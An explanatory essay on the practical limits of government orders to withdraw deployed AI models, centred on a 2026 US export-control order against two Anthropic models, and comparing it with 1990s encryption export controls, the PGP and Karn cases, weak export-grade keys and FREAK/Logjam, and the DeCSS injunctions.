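# Government orders to withdraw deployed AI models, and their practical limits

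## What it means to withdraw an AI model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

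A withdrawal is any compelled end or suspension of a deployed model's availability, and the suspension of access to Fable 5 was one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Strictly speaking, a recall is an attempt to retrieve or disable copies already in users' hands, and Fable 5's users had only accounts that let them use the model on someone else's computers. Most of what a government can and cannot do about a deployed model depends on who physically holds copies of it.

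### Where the copies are

A trained AI model is one or more files of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its job well. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes weights as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send prompts to those servers and receive answers back. The developer may not be the only company that holds the weights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. It runs each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot access, inside AWS's own network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.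 Bedrock offers Fable 5, and AWS keeps all of that model's traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. At least two companies therefore run working copies of Fable 5, and an official who wants it withdrawn has to consider both.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy, modify and run. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most of their developers keep back the training data and the training pipeline. The list of holders is long. It includes the developer, download sites such as Hugging Face, cloud companies that rent out access to the model, and every person or firm that has fetched the file. Some of these people train the model further and publish the result, which makes them distributors of something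 new. On Hugging Face there are thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations noted in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Some arrangements fall in between, such as sending the weights to one partner under contract. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy testing, counts even this as a release that the provider cannot take back. That may be too strong when the partner is a large company with a lot to lose, but the provider does depend on the partner's good behaviour once the file is on the partner's disk. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", since a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again.

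### Four different orders

"Take the model down" can mean stop serving it, stop distributing it, delete the copies, or stop using it. Each of these binds different people, and a government would have to check compliance with each in a different way.

An order to stop serving a model binds everyone who runs it for others, meaning the developer, its cloud partners and, for an open-weight model, any company that rents out access. These companies are chokepoints because most use has to pass through them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a host can use as monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. It adds that the developer loses all of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. Officials can easily check whether a host has complied by opening an account, sending a prompt and seeing whether the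 model responds.

It is harder to tell whether the company still runs the model internally or sells it under another name. Relabelling is a real possibility. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already one underlying model under two names, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos. The order's drafters therefore have to decide whether it covers a product or a set of weights.

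An order to stop serving only some people is much harder to obey and to check than an order to stop serving everyone. Users sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, and a virtual private network can hide their location. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made both points about the June order, and added that nothing in it stopped Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. An order about foreign nationals therefore became a shutdown for everyone, which still did not address any answers Americans might already have passed on.

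An order to stop distributing a model applies to anyone who hands out the weights, whether the developer, a download site or the operator of a mirror. It has little effect on a purely hosted model beyond blocking transfers to new partners. For an open-weight model it is the obvious first step, and an official can check a download page by trying the link, but that page is only one of several sources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as spreading across borders and resisting control by any single developer. A mirror in another country is also under another government's law. Where such an order works, it slows the spread of new copies but does not remove existing ones.

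To remove existing copies of a model, a government has to order their holders to delete them, and it can only contact the holders it knows of. With an open-weight model, neither the government nor the developer knows most of the holders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is difficult even to understand how far these models have spread.

Even a known holder that wants to comply would have difficulty proving that it has deleted every copy of a model. With physical exports, the R Street Institute explains, inspectors track stock by serial number, assess the storage site, and visit to confirm that the item is where it should be. These methods don't work as well for a file, because someone can copy it perfectly and leave the original in place. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing individual training records from language models,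 describes a similar limit. Its procedure clears the records from one data store but establishes nothing about backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies. With model weights, an inspector can likewise establish that a particular disk no longer holds the file, but for everything else the government has to rely on the holder's word and the threat of penalties for lying.

Last, a government can order people to stop using a model, including those who run it on their own machines. This is simplest with people who already answer to the government. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, while everyone else could continue. Enforcing an order against private users with their own hardware is harder, because the government would need some way to see what their computers are doing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes hardware-based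 monitoring mechanisms that verify what computations a machine runs and for whom. It notes that these mechanisms cannot detect every kind of threat, and that some require specialised hardware, which people who intend to evade an order have good reason not to buy.

The June order was in effect an order to stop serving. Because Anthropic kept the weights instead of deleting every copy, it could promise to begin restoring access the day after the department relented.

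### Copying a file and switching off a service

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the hosted and open-weight cases are. Take a model of one trillion parameters. That is large but not exotic: Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, has released an open model on that scale. Suppose the holder stores each parameter in 4 bits, a common form of compression. The size of the file is then

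1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 4 bits = 4,000,000,000,000 bits = 500 gigabytes,

since a byte is 8 bits. A line that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second needs 4,000 seconds to send it. That is about 67 minutes. The file also fits on an ordinary portable drive. At 16 bits per parameter it grows to 2,000 gigabytes and the transfer takes just under four and a half hours, which is an inconvenience and no more.

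Anyone who receives a copy can also send it to others. If each holder kept passing on one copy at a time at that speed, the number of copies would double every 67 minutes, and one copy would become 1,024 in a little over eleven hours. People don't share files this methodically, but the calculation gives a sense of how long a government has after a release it regrets before it can no longer list the holders.

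Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had disabled both hosted models by midnight. In those six hours and 39 minutes, the line in the example would have completed almost six copies of the file. A hosted service stops when the few companies that run its servers stop responding to requests, whether it has ten customers or hundreds of millions.

Copying a model of this size is cheap, but running it at a useful speed takes a set of expensive chips to hold those 500 gigabytes in fast memory. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford the computing power and the expertise. A government that cannot reach the copies may therefore still be able to limit their use through the companies that rent out the machines. This gives it less control than it would have over a developer's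 own servers, and that control weakens as hardware improves or as people make smaller models that do the same work.

### How US export control works

Commerce had no statute on withdrawing AI models, so it used export control law, which was developed to regulate things that cross borders.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. *Part 734* of the regulations sets their scope, which includes most things in the United States and most things of US origin anywhere in the world. The regulations do not cover unclassified software published without restrictions on its further spread, for instance on a public website, though special rules apply to encryption software and to files that direct a machine to make gun parts.

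If the regulations cover the item, the exporter checks whether this export needs a licence, the government's permission for the transaction. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items it controls for stated reasons. Anything covered but not listed is labelled EAR99, and exporters can usually ship it without a licence.

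Because the export regulations exempt published software, a developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download probably takes the model outside the regulations, as well as spreading copies of it. Export control is therefore strongest over models whose weights a company has kept private.

In these rules, "export" covers more than sending an item out of the country. It also includes the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a German engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats the employer as having exported it to Germany. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The deemed export rule is also why the June order reached Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lawyers dispute whether sending a prompt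 to a hosted model and receiving an answer is an export.

BIS normally imposes new controls by publishing a rule, which takes time. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for specified exports, even of items that BIS did not previously control. BIS (2024) told industry that each letter sets out which items or activities need a licence, how to apply and how the bureau will review applications, and that a company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. In 2022 the bureau used such letters to restrict chip companies before its formal rule of 7 October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

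Commerce used the same instrument in June. In its letter, Commerce told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, including deemed exports, according to the wording that Bloomberg obtained and News Times carried in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce did not formally ban any exports. A firm with a dozen foreign customers could have filed a dozen applications, but for a consumer service with users all over the world, such a licence requirement amounts to a ban.

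### Three tests for a withdrawal order

Whether an order to withdraw a model works depends on how success is defined. The simplest test is whether the order reaches the copies of the model. The June order reached at least the copies that mattered, because a handful of companies ran them all. An order to take down a download page reaches only the copy on that page, not the copies people have already downloaded.

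A government orders a withdrawal to reduce harmful use, which does not depend only on how many copies the order reaches. Anthropic maintains that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already find the software flaws that worried the government. If that is right, switching off every copy of Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers who wanted those flaws. On the other hand, an order that misses thousands of copies may still cut misuse substantially if most would-be misusers cannot find the remaining copies or cannot afford to run them.

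A withdrawal order should also be judged by how it affects other people. Customers lose a tool they have built on, and security staff lose one they use to find and repair flaws. Rozenshtein observed that a control on the weights could even shut out some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix the problem that prompted the order. The order may also harm the country that issued it. The R Street Institute argued that foreign governments would see the June order as a warning against depending on American models, and would build their own or look for other suppliers. Some of the available alternatives are open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

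## Encryption export controls, 1991 to 2000

The US government has tried before to control software it could not switch off. During the 1990s it tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, although the programs ran on users' own computers and anyone could copy them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies preferred that foreigners not use it because they intercept foreign communications.

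The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. The department could take as long as it liked to decide, and no court could review a refusal. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a National Research Council committee of lawyers, computer scientists and people from the intelligence world, is the fullest account of the system. The committee found that officials wanted to delay strong encryption, though they did not expect to hold it back for ever. They also wanted to see what companies were building, and a company had to show them its product to get a licence.

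In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed that mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. The committee looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits, found none, and suspected a political compromise.

### PGP

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email. Each PGP user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user, and a secret key, which decrypts them. Two strangers can therefore write privately without first meeting to agree on a password. From 1992 PGP encrypted the text itself with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, far longer than the export rules favoured.

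Zimmermann gave the program to friends. "It was a political statement," his lawyer said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, where people in other countries could download it. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put it on the Internet himself, according to *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), a notice in a security newsletter of the IEEE, an engineering society.

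By 1993 Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was the target of a criminal investigation. Charles Arthur reported in The Independent that exporting encryption without a licence carried a maximum of 51 months in prison. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to say why. By then PGP had become one of the most widely used programs for secure email. A conviction might have deterred others, but it could not have retrieved the copies of PGP already in circulation.

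The PGP investigation may have had a reasonable basis. The National Research Council pointed out that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, while 20 million copies might. On this view, officials were worried about the growing number of PGP users, but the regulations did not mention the number of users, so the government had to treat the matter as an illegal export. Fear of the rules probably held some software back. The council's committee concluded that small firms, which had no export lawyers, were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

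PGP's supporters also found a legal way to send the program abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, as a book. The government did not stop people exporting printed books. According to the website Phreak FM (2026), a foreign reader could scan the book and have working source code within hours. That seems optimistic. When PGP's makers printed version 5.0 in 1997, the code filled twelve volumes and more than 6,000 pages, and some 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning it and correcting the errors. But they only had to do it once, because everyone else could then download the result.

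### The same code in a book and on a disk

Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested the distinction between printed and electronic code. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. State answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and State classified the disk as a "defense article", in the same legal category as military encryption equipment. He appealed twice inside the department, lost both times, and sued.

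In 1996, Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the President put on the munitions list, so Karn could not argue that the State Department had misclassified the disk and had only his constitutional claims left.

Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected source code. The government was restricting the disk because a computer could use the code to hide messages from American intelligence, and Richey saw no sign that the government objected to any idea the code expressed. He therefore applied the lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. A restriction passes if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than that interest requires. Karn objected that foreigners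 could already get the code from the book or the Internet. Richey would not consider how much harm the disk would add, because he regarded that as a foreign policy judgment for the President.

Karn also argued that it was irrational to restrict export of the disk but not the book. Richey rejected this argument because Karn had conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

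The National Research Council thought that the State Department's position had a certain logic. An adversary who has to type in the code has more work and more chances to make mistakes, and the government was counting on many such small obstacles. But the committee also wrote that the export regime, "when pushed to an extreme," looked "manifestly ridiculous". The PGP case suggests that one of these obstacles had little effect, since it delayed the European volunteers who scanned the code by weeks and did not delay anyone after them.

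### Why 40-bit keys were weak

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, each of which is 0 or 1. If a cipher has no other flaw, an eavesdropper can still try every key until the message makes sense, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. A 1-bit key has two possible values, a 2-bit key has four, and each further bit doubles the number. A 40-bit key has

2 × 2 × … × 2 (40 times) = 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

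possible values. On average the searcher finds the right one about halfway through.

Computers of the time could test hundreds of thousands of keys per second, which made it practical to search a trillion keys. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French computing research institute, broke a 40-bit message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and searched a little over half the keys in eight days. In August about 200 people cooperating over the Internet broke a second challenge in 31.8 hours, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. In January 1996 a student at MIT repeated Doligez's feat in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

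RSA Data Security, the company that sold the approved ciphers, offered $1,000 to whoever first broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Ian Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced that he had done it in just under three and a half hours. The message he recovered read "This is why you should use a longer key." He had used about 250 idle university machines, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour.

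At Goldberg's speed, a search of every possible key would take the following times.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 117 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years |
| 75 bits | 3.8 × 10^22 | 43 million years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.4 trillion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.9 × 10^23 years |

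Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 65,536 but adds almost nothing to the user's computing time. The export limit therefore saved nobody any money or time, and only made messages easier to read for anyone with enough computers, which by 1997 included a student.

Even 56-bit keys were soon broken. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own cipher for unclassified data, used keys of this length. Volunteers on the Internet broke a DES message in about 90 days in 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. By Clayton's figures, the machine tested almost 89 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

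Cryptographers had warned of this. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted to export stronger products, had commissioned the work. Clayton thinks the estimates of what special-purpose chips could do were optimistic, but he reckons this changes the recommended length by only a couple of bits.

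The rules also limited the keys that two computers use to agree on a secret. For RSA, the best-known public-key method, the limit was 512 bits. RSA key lengths are not comparable with those in the table, because an attacker can look for the two prime numbers whose product is the public key, which is much faster than trying every key. In 1999 researchers used 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer to factor a 512-bit number in 5.2 months, after 2.2 months of preparation. This was a serious effort at the time, but factoring a number of that size later became much cheaper.

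### What foreigners could buy elsewhere

American companies complained that the controls were losing them foreign customers to foreign suppliers. Their best evidence was an ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, which had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones.

The National Research Council had some doubts about the list. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. When committee members read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, they found elementary mistakes. One British product let users choose a single-character key, and the manual for another advised a company to use one master key for everybody. The committee also said it had no reason to think American specialist products were better on average.

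Three years later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the survey at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, nearly 23 per cent more than the 656 products from 29 countries counted in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers the team classed as strong, such as IDEA or Triple DES.

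So about a fifth of the products had strong encryption on this definition. That would have been plenty of choice for a foreign bank with a technical department. However, the count does not measure how many people used the products, and part of the increase came from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company, founded in 1996, that made the other five. The sponsors also had an interest in a high number. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, an American security software company.

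The individual companies in the survey are better evidence of harm to American firms than the totals. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold Internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A US government advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, credited it with half of the European Internet banking market by 1998. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish firm, sold a program that added stronger encryption to American browsers. It routed a browser's web traffic through its own software and encrypted it with a 128-bit key, regardless of the browser's own limit. Foreign users could therefore get stronger security without giving up the American browser.

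### What the controls delayed

The National Research Council argued that the controls had worked because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or word processor, and in the mid-1990s those programs were mainly American. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and a government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. American firms could not easily sell strong encryption abroad, and foreign firms had not yet replaced them as suppliers.

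The foreign products and free downloads were mostly separate programs. A user had to find one, install it, and persuade other people to do the same. Large companies, whose purchases drove the market, wanted software from a reputable supplier that offered support. The controls slowed the adoption of encryption as a default in products that millions of people use. An intelligence agency that collects messages in bulk loses much more from such defaults than from a few experts who encrypt their own messages. Controls on products like Netscape did not affect the major powers' own communications, which unbreakable ciphers already protected.

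It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Americans were free to use any encryption they liked, and they did not use much either. The committee thought that low demand and the export rules both contributed, but it could not separate their effects. Its estimate of the cost was also uncertain. The affected market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, but the upper estimates were more than a hundred times higher.

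The delay also affected Americans, whom the law did not restrict. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in the United States with 128-bit encryption and offered a free download with 40-bit encryption, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the free version. Microsoft shipped one edition of Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. One product was cheaper to make, sell and support than two. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the sale of encryption products inside the United States. Companies that cannot easily tell foreigners from Americans give everyone only what foreigners are allowed to have, which also caused Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026.

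In a 1994 letter, the State Department indicated that someone could post encryption software online if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach it. Alternatively, the owner could put the file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name next to a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only, though a foreigner could ignore the notice and download the file.

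The National Research Council committee recommended that the government relax the controls but keep some of them. It concluded that controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge, and that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run. In the meantime, it expected controls to give the intelligence agencies time to adapt. It proposed making products with 56-bit DES easy to export. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke 56-bit DES, which suggested that the committee's proposal had been too cautious.

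### The courts and the retreat

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which put it under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that Commerce would use against Anthropic thirty years later. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that the new rules allowed exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan to build key recovery into its products. Key recovery is a spare way to decrypt the data, which police or intelligence agencies could then demand. Commerce limited this offer to two years. It also refused to give encryption software the exemption that other published software had, which is why the regulations still have special provisions for it.

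Lawsuits over code as speech continued after the transfer. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had sued in 1995 to publish an encryption algorithm he had written, both as a paper and as a program. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. In 1997 she held that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they required people to get official permission before they spoke. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in May 1999. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

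Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code but would need a licence for the electronic version, the same distinction the State Department had made in Karn's case. Junger lost in the trial court, which regarded source code mainly as a device that makes a computer do something. In April 2000 the federal appeals court for his region reversed the decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts could still consider what the code does when it runs, and that a strong enough government interest might justify a restriction. It sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the new export rules.

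Neither man therefore won a final judgment that the government could not control encryption exports. House and Senate committees approved bills on the subject in 1999, but the bills went no further in Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

The Clinton administration voluntarily relaxed the controls, announcing a new policy in September 1999. The Commerce Department published the rules in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to customers almost anywhere outside a few embargoed countries. Anyone could post encryption source code on the Internet if they told the department where it was. The lawsuits, the broken keys and complaints from an industry that was about to do much of its business online probably encouraged the change. By then, keeping strong encryption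 from foreigners would also have meant restricting several hundred foreign products.

### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first select which encryption to use. Because of the export rules, engineers in the 1990s included weak "export-grade" options in both browsers and servers, so that an American server could connect to a browser sold abroad. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many servers continued to offer them.

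In March 2015 a group that included researchers at INRIA disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade RSA, which roughly a third of secure websites still accepted, and the server sent back a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected the weak key because it had not asked for one, but a bug in software from Apple, Google and several other companies made it accept. The attacker then factored the key and could read or alter everything that followed. Factoring a 512-bit number had taken months in 1999, but by 2015 it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same weak key for every visitor until they restarted, so an attacker could factor one key and use it against many people.

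Two months later David Adrian and colleagues disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a secret. Logjam exploited the protocol's failure to protect the choice of export-grade encryption from tampering, rather than a bug in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers also used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute and attack 7 per cent of the million most popular sites that used secure connections.

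There is no public record of criminals exploiting either flaw on a large scale. Engineers share the blame for the flaws, since they wrote the bugs and left old options switched on for fifteen years, but neither attack would have been possible without the 512-bit keys that the export rules encouraged. The government could repeal those rules in a day, but doing so did not remove the weak software from millions of machines that it did not control.

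### From encryption to AI models

William Reinsch was the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls under Clinton, and administered the encryption rules after 1996. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, he compares those rules with the order against Anthropic. He argues that a government that controls too little lets adversaries get technology with military uses, while one that controls too much deprives its own companies of the sales that fund their next products and drives customers to foreign suppliers who may eventually overtake them. He says excessive controls did this to encryption, night vision equipment and commercial satellites. He thinks no level of control avoids both dangers, and would rather the United States concentrate on staying ahead.

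Brokat and other foreign firms won customers because of the American export rules. But American companies still made the leading browsers and operating systems when the controls ended, so their losses were in specialised markets. One reason may be that the government relaxed the rules in stages, before foreign firms had time to take more business. Foreign alternatives to American AI models already exist, and some are free to download.

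Foreigners needed very little to replace American encryption products. The methods were in textbooks, a competent programmer could write a working version, and any personal computer could run it. A description of a frontier model is not enough to rebuild it, because training takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of expertise. The weights are also too large to export as a printed book, as PGP's source code was. Printed at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, a 500-gigabyte model would fill about 333 million pages, while PGP 5.0 needed some 6,000. The judges in Bernstein's and Junger's cases accepted source code as speech because people can read it, and it is less clear that a page of weights would mean anything to a reader.

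Controls on a model that its developer keeps on its own servers should therefore work much better than the controls on encryption did. In the 1990s the government could restrict the sale of a program but could not stop one already on a user's computer. A developer that hosts its model can switch it off. It can also retire a weakened foreign edition completely, without leaving the kind of remnant that FREAK exploited.

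Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the copies are as hard to retrieve as copies of PGP were. The argument from the encryption years that still applies is that most people use what comes with the products they already have. A government might therefore slow the use of an open-weight model by keeping it out of popular applications. The cost of running the model would also limit its use, which was never the case with PGP.

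Whether it is enough to make a withdrawn model inconvenient to download depends on the danger. The intelligence agencies of the 1990s could tolerate expert users of encryption because they were trying to preserve their ability to monitor everybody else. An official who fears that a model will find flaws in the software of banks or power stations is worried about the experts. One well-funded group with one copy might do the damage, and an inconvenient download would not deter it.

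## Orders against software already in circulation, 1999 to 2025

In January 2000, the same month the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption rules, judges in New York and California ordered people to remove DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, from their websites. Hundreds of sites already offered it. Governments later tried to restrict commercial spyware, the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, and antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. How well the orders worked depended largely on how much each program needed someone else's help to keep working.

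### DeCSS

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS, which used a 40-bit key, the length that American export rules favoured. Companies that made DVD players had to license the technology and keep its keys secret. Nobody had yet released a licensed player for Linux, a free operating system. In the autumn of 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online took apart the software of a licensed player and found the keys. Their program, DeCSS, decrypted a film and saved it on the user's hard disk, where it could be copied.

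DeCSS appeared online on 6 October. Programmers had been hoping for something like it since at least July, when a contributor to the news site Slashdot urged others to download some earlier DVD code and share it widely in case it turned out to be illegal. Another wrote that coders who had seen an algorithm "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains". In November the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters to website owners and hosting companies, and about 25 sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Johansen removed the program from his own site, but a link to it was back a month later.

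The industry went to court in late December, 82 days after the program appeared. Protesters handed out disks at the California courthouse, wore parts of the code on T-shirts, and held contests for new ways to spread it.

In New York, eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and offered DeCSS on its website. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him in January to stop offering it. Corley took the program down but kept a list of links to other sites that had it, and urged readers around the world to post more copies. By July the list had grown to nearly 500 sites. In August, after a trial, Kaplan banned the links as well.

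Corley had argued that an injunction would be futile because the program was already in circulation. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Kaplan admitted that this troubled him. But he reasoned that if he accepted the argument, anyone who expected an injunction could defeat it by persuading enough other people to break the law too. He compared Corley to a man about to set fire to a pasture, whom a court can stop even if a wildfire is already burning towards it. Corley's site was also popular, so each day it might supply the program to somebody who didn't yet have it. Kaplan thought the ban on links would matter most for foreign sites, which an American court might not be able to reach directly.

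The California case had the opposite result. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, claimed that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. The trial judge granted an injunction because he feared that refusing one would reward people for stealing secrets and publishing them as fast as possible. The California Court of Appeal shared some of that concern but reversed the decision in 2004. The court held that anyone interested could already get the program by the time the association sued, and that an injunction cannot protect a secret that no longer exists. It added that posting a secret on the Internet does not always destroy it, since an obscure or short-lived page might go unnoticed.

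Both courts knew that hundreds of sites had the program, but they ruled differently because they applied different laws. Trade secret law protects information only while it is secret, whereas the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which Kaplan ruled, bans anyone from offering a tool designed to break copy protection, even if many others offer it. Export control is closer to trade secret law because the regulations exempt most software that its owner has published. A government that wants to stop people redistributing a published AI model would do better with a law like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

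### What the DeCSS injunction could not reach

The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York bound Corley, his company, and the people who worked for them. Everyone else faced only a warning that the studios might sue them next. *A bug in the legal code?*, a Salon article carried by Linux Today, reported that copies of the program were plentiful nearly four weeks later. *2600* had replaced its links with a plain text list of more than 200 web addresses, which readers could paste into a browser. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the injunction in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), but by then the program existed in many forms.

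David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of DeCSS in an online gallery. One programmer had shortened the descrambling code to 434 bytes, small enough to fit on a business card. Another, in Finland, had hidden DeCSS in the digits of a very long prime number. Tech Insider's *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery* quotes a film industry representative who said the industry was worried about devices that decrypt films. "Your T-shirt cannot do that," he said. He left it to the courts to decide which versions counted as devices.

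American law did not bind Johansen, and Norwegian courts acquitted him. Prosecutors had sought a 90-day suspended sentence, a $2,940 fine and the confiscation of his computer equipment, according to CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again*. An appeals court confirmed his acquittal in December 2003. It held that he could copy DVDs he had bought, and that the prosecution had not proved that anyone else had used DeCSS to copy films unlawfully. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the possibility of others using the program unlawfully was not enough to convict him of attempting to help them, as long as it also had a lawful use.

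A search on AltaVista, then a leading search engine, turned up 28 English-language sites offering DeCSS in January 2001 and 23 in March 2003. Seven sites kept the program up throughout. Search engines missed obscure sites, so the real numbers were surely higher. Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with the injunction, because better programs for copying DVDs had come along. Several of the remaining sites seem to have kept DeCSS mainly as a protest. In *The limits of DeCSS posting*, Eschenfelder, Desai and colleagues found that the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and France had the most copies in Europe. They found none in mainland China.

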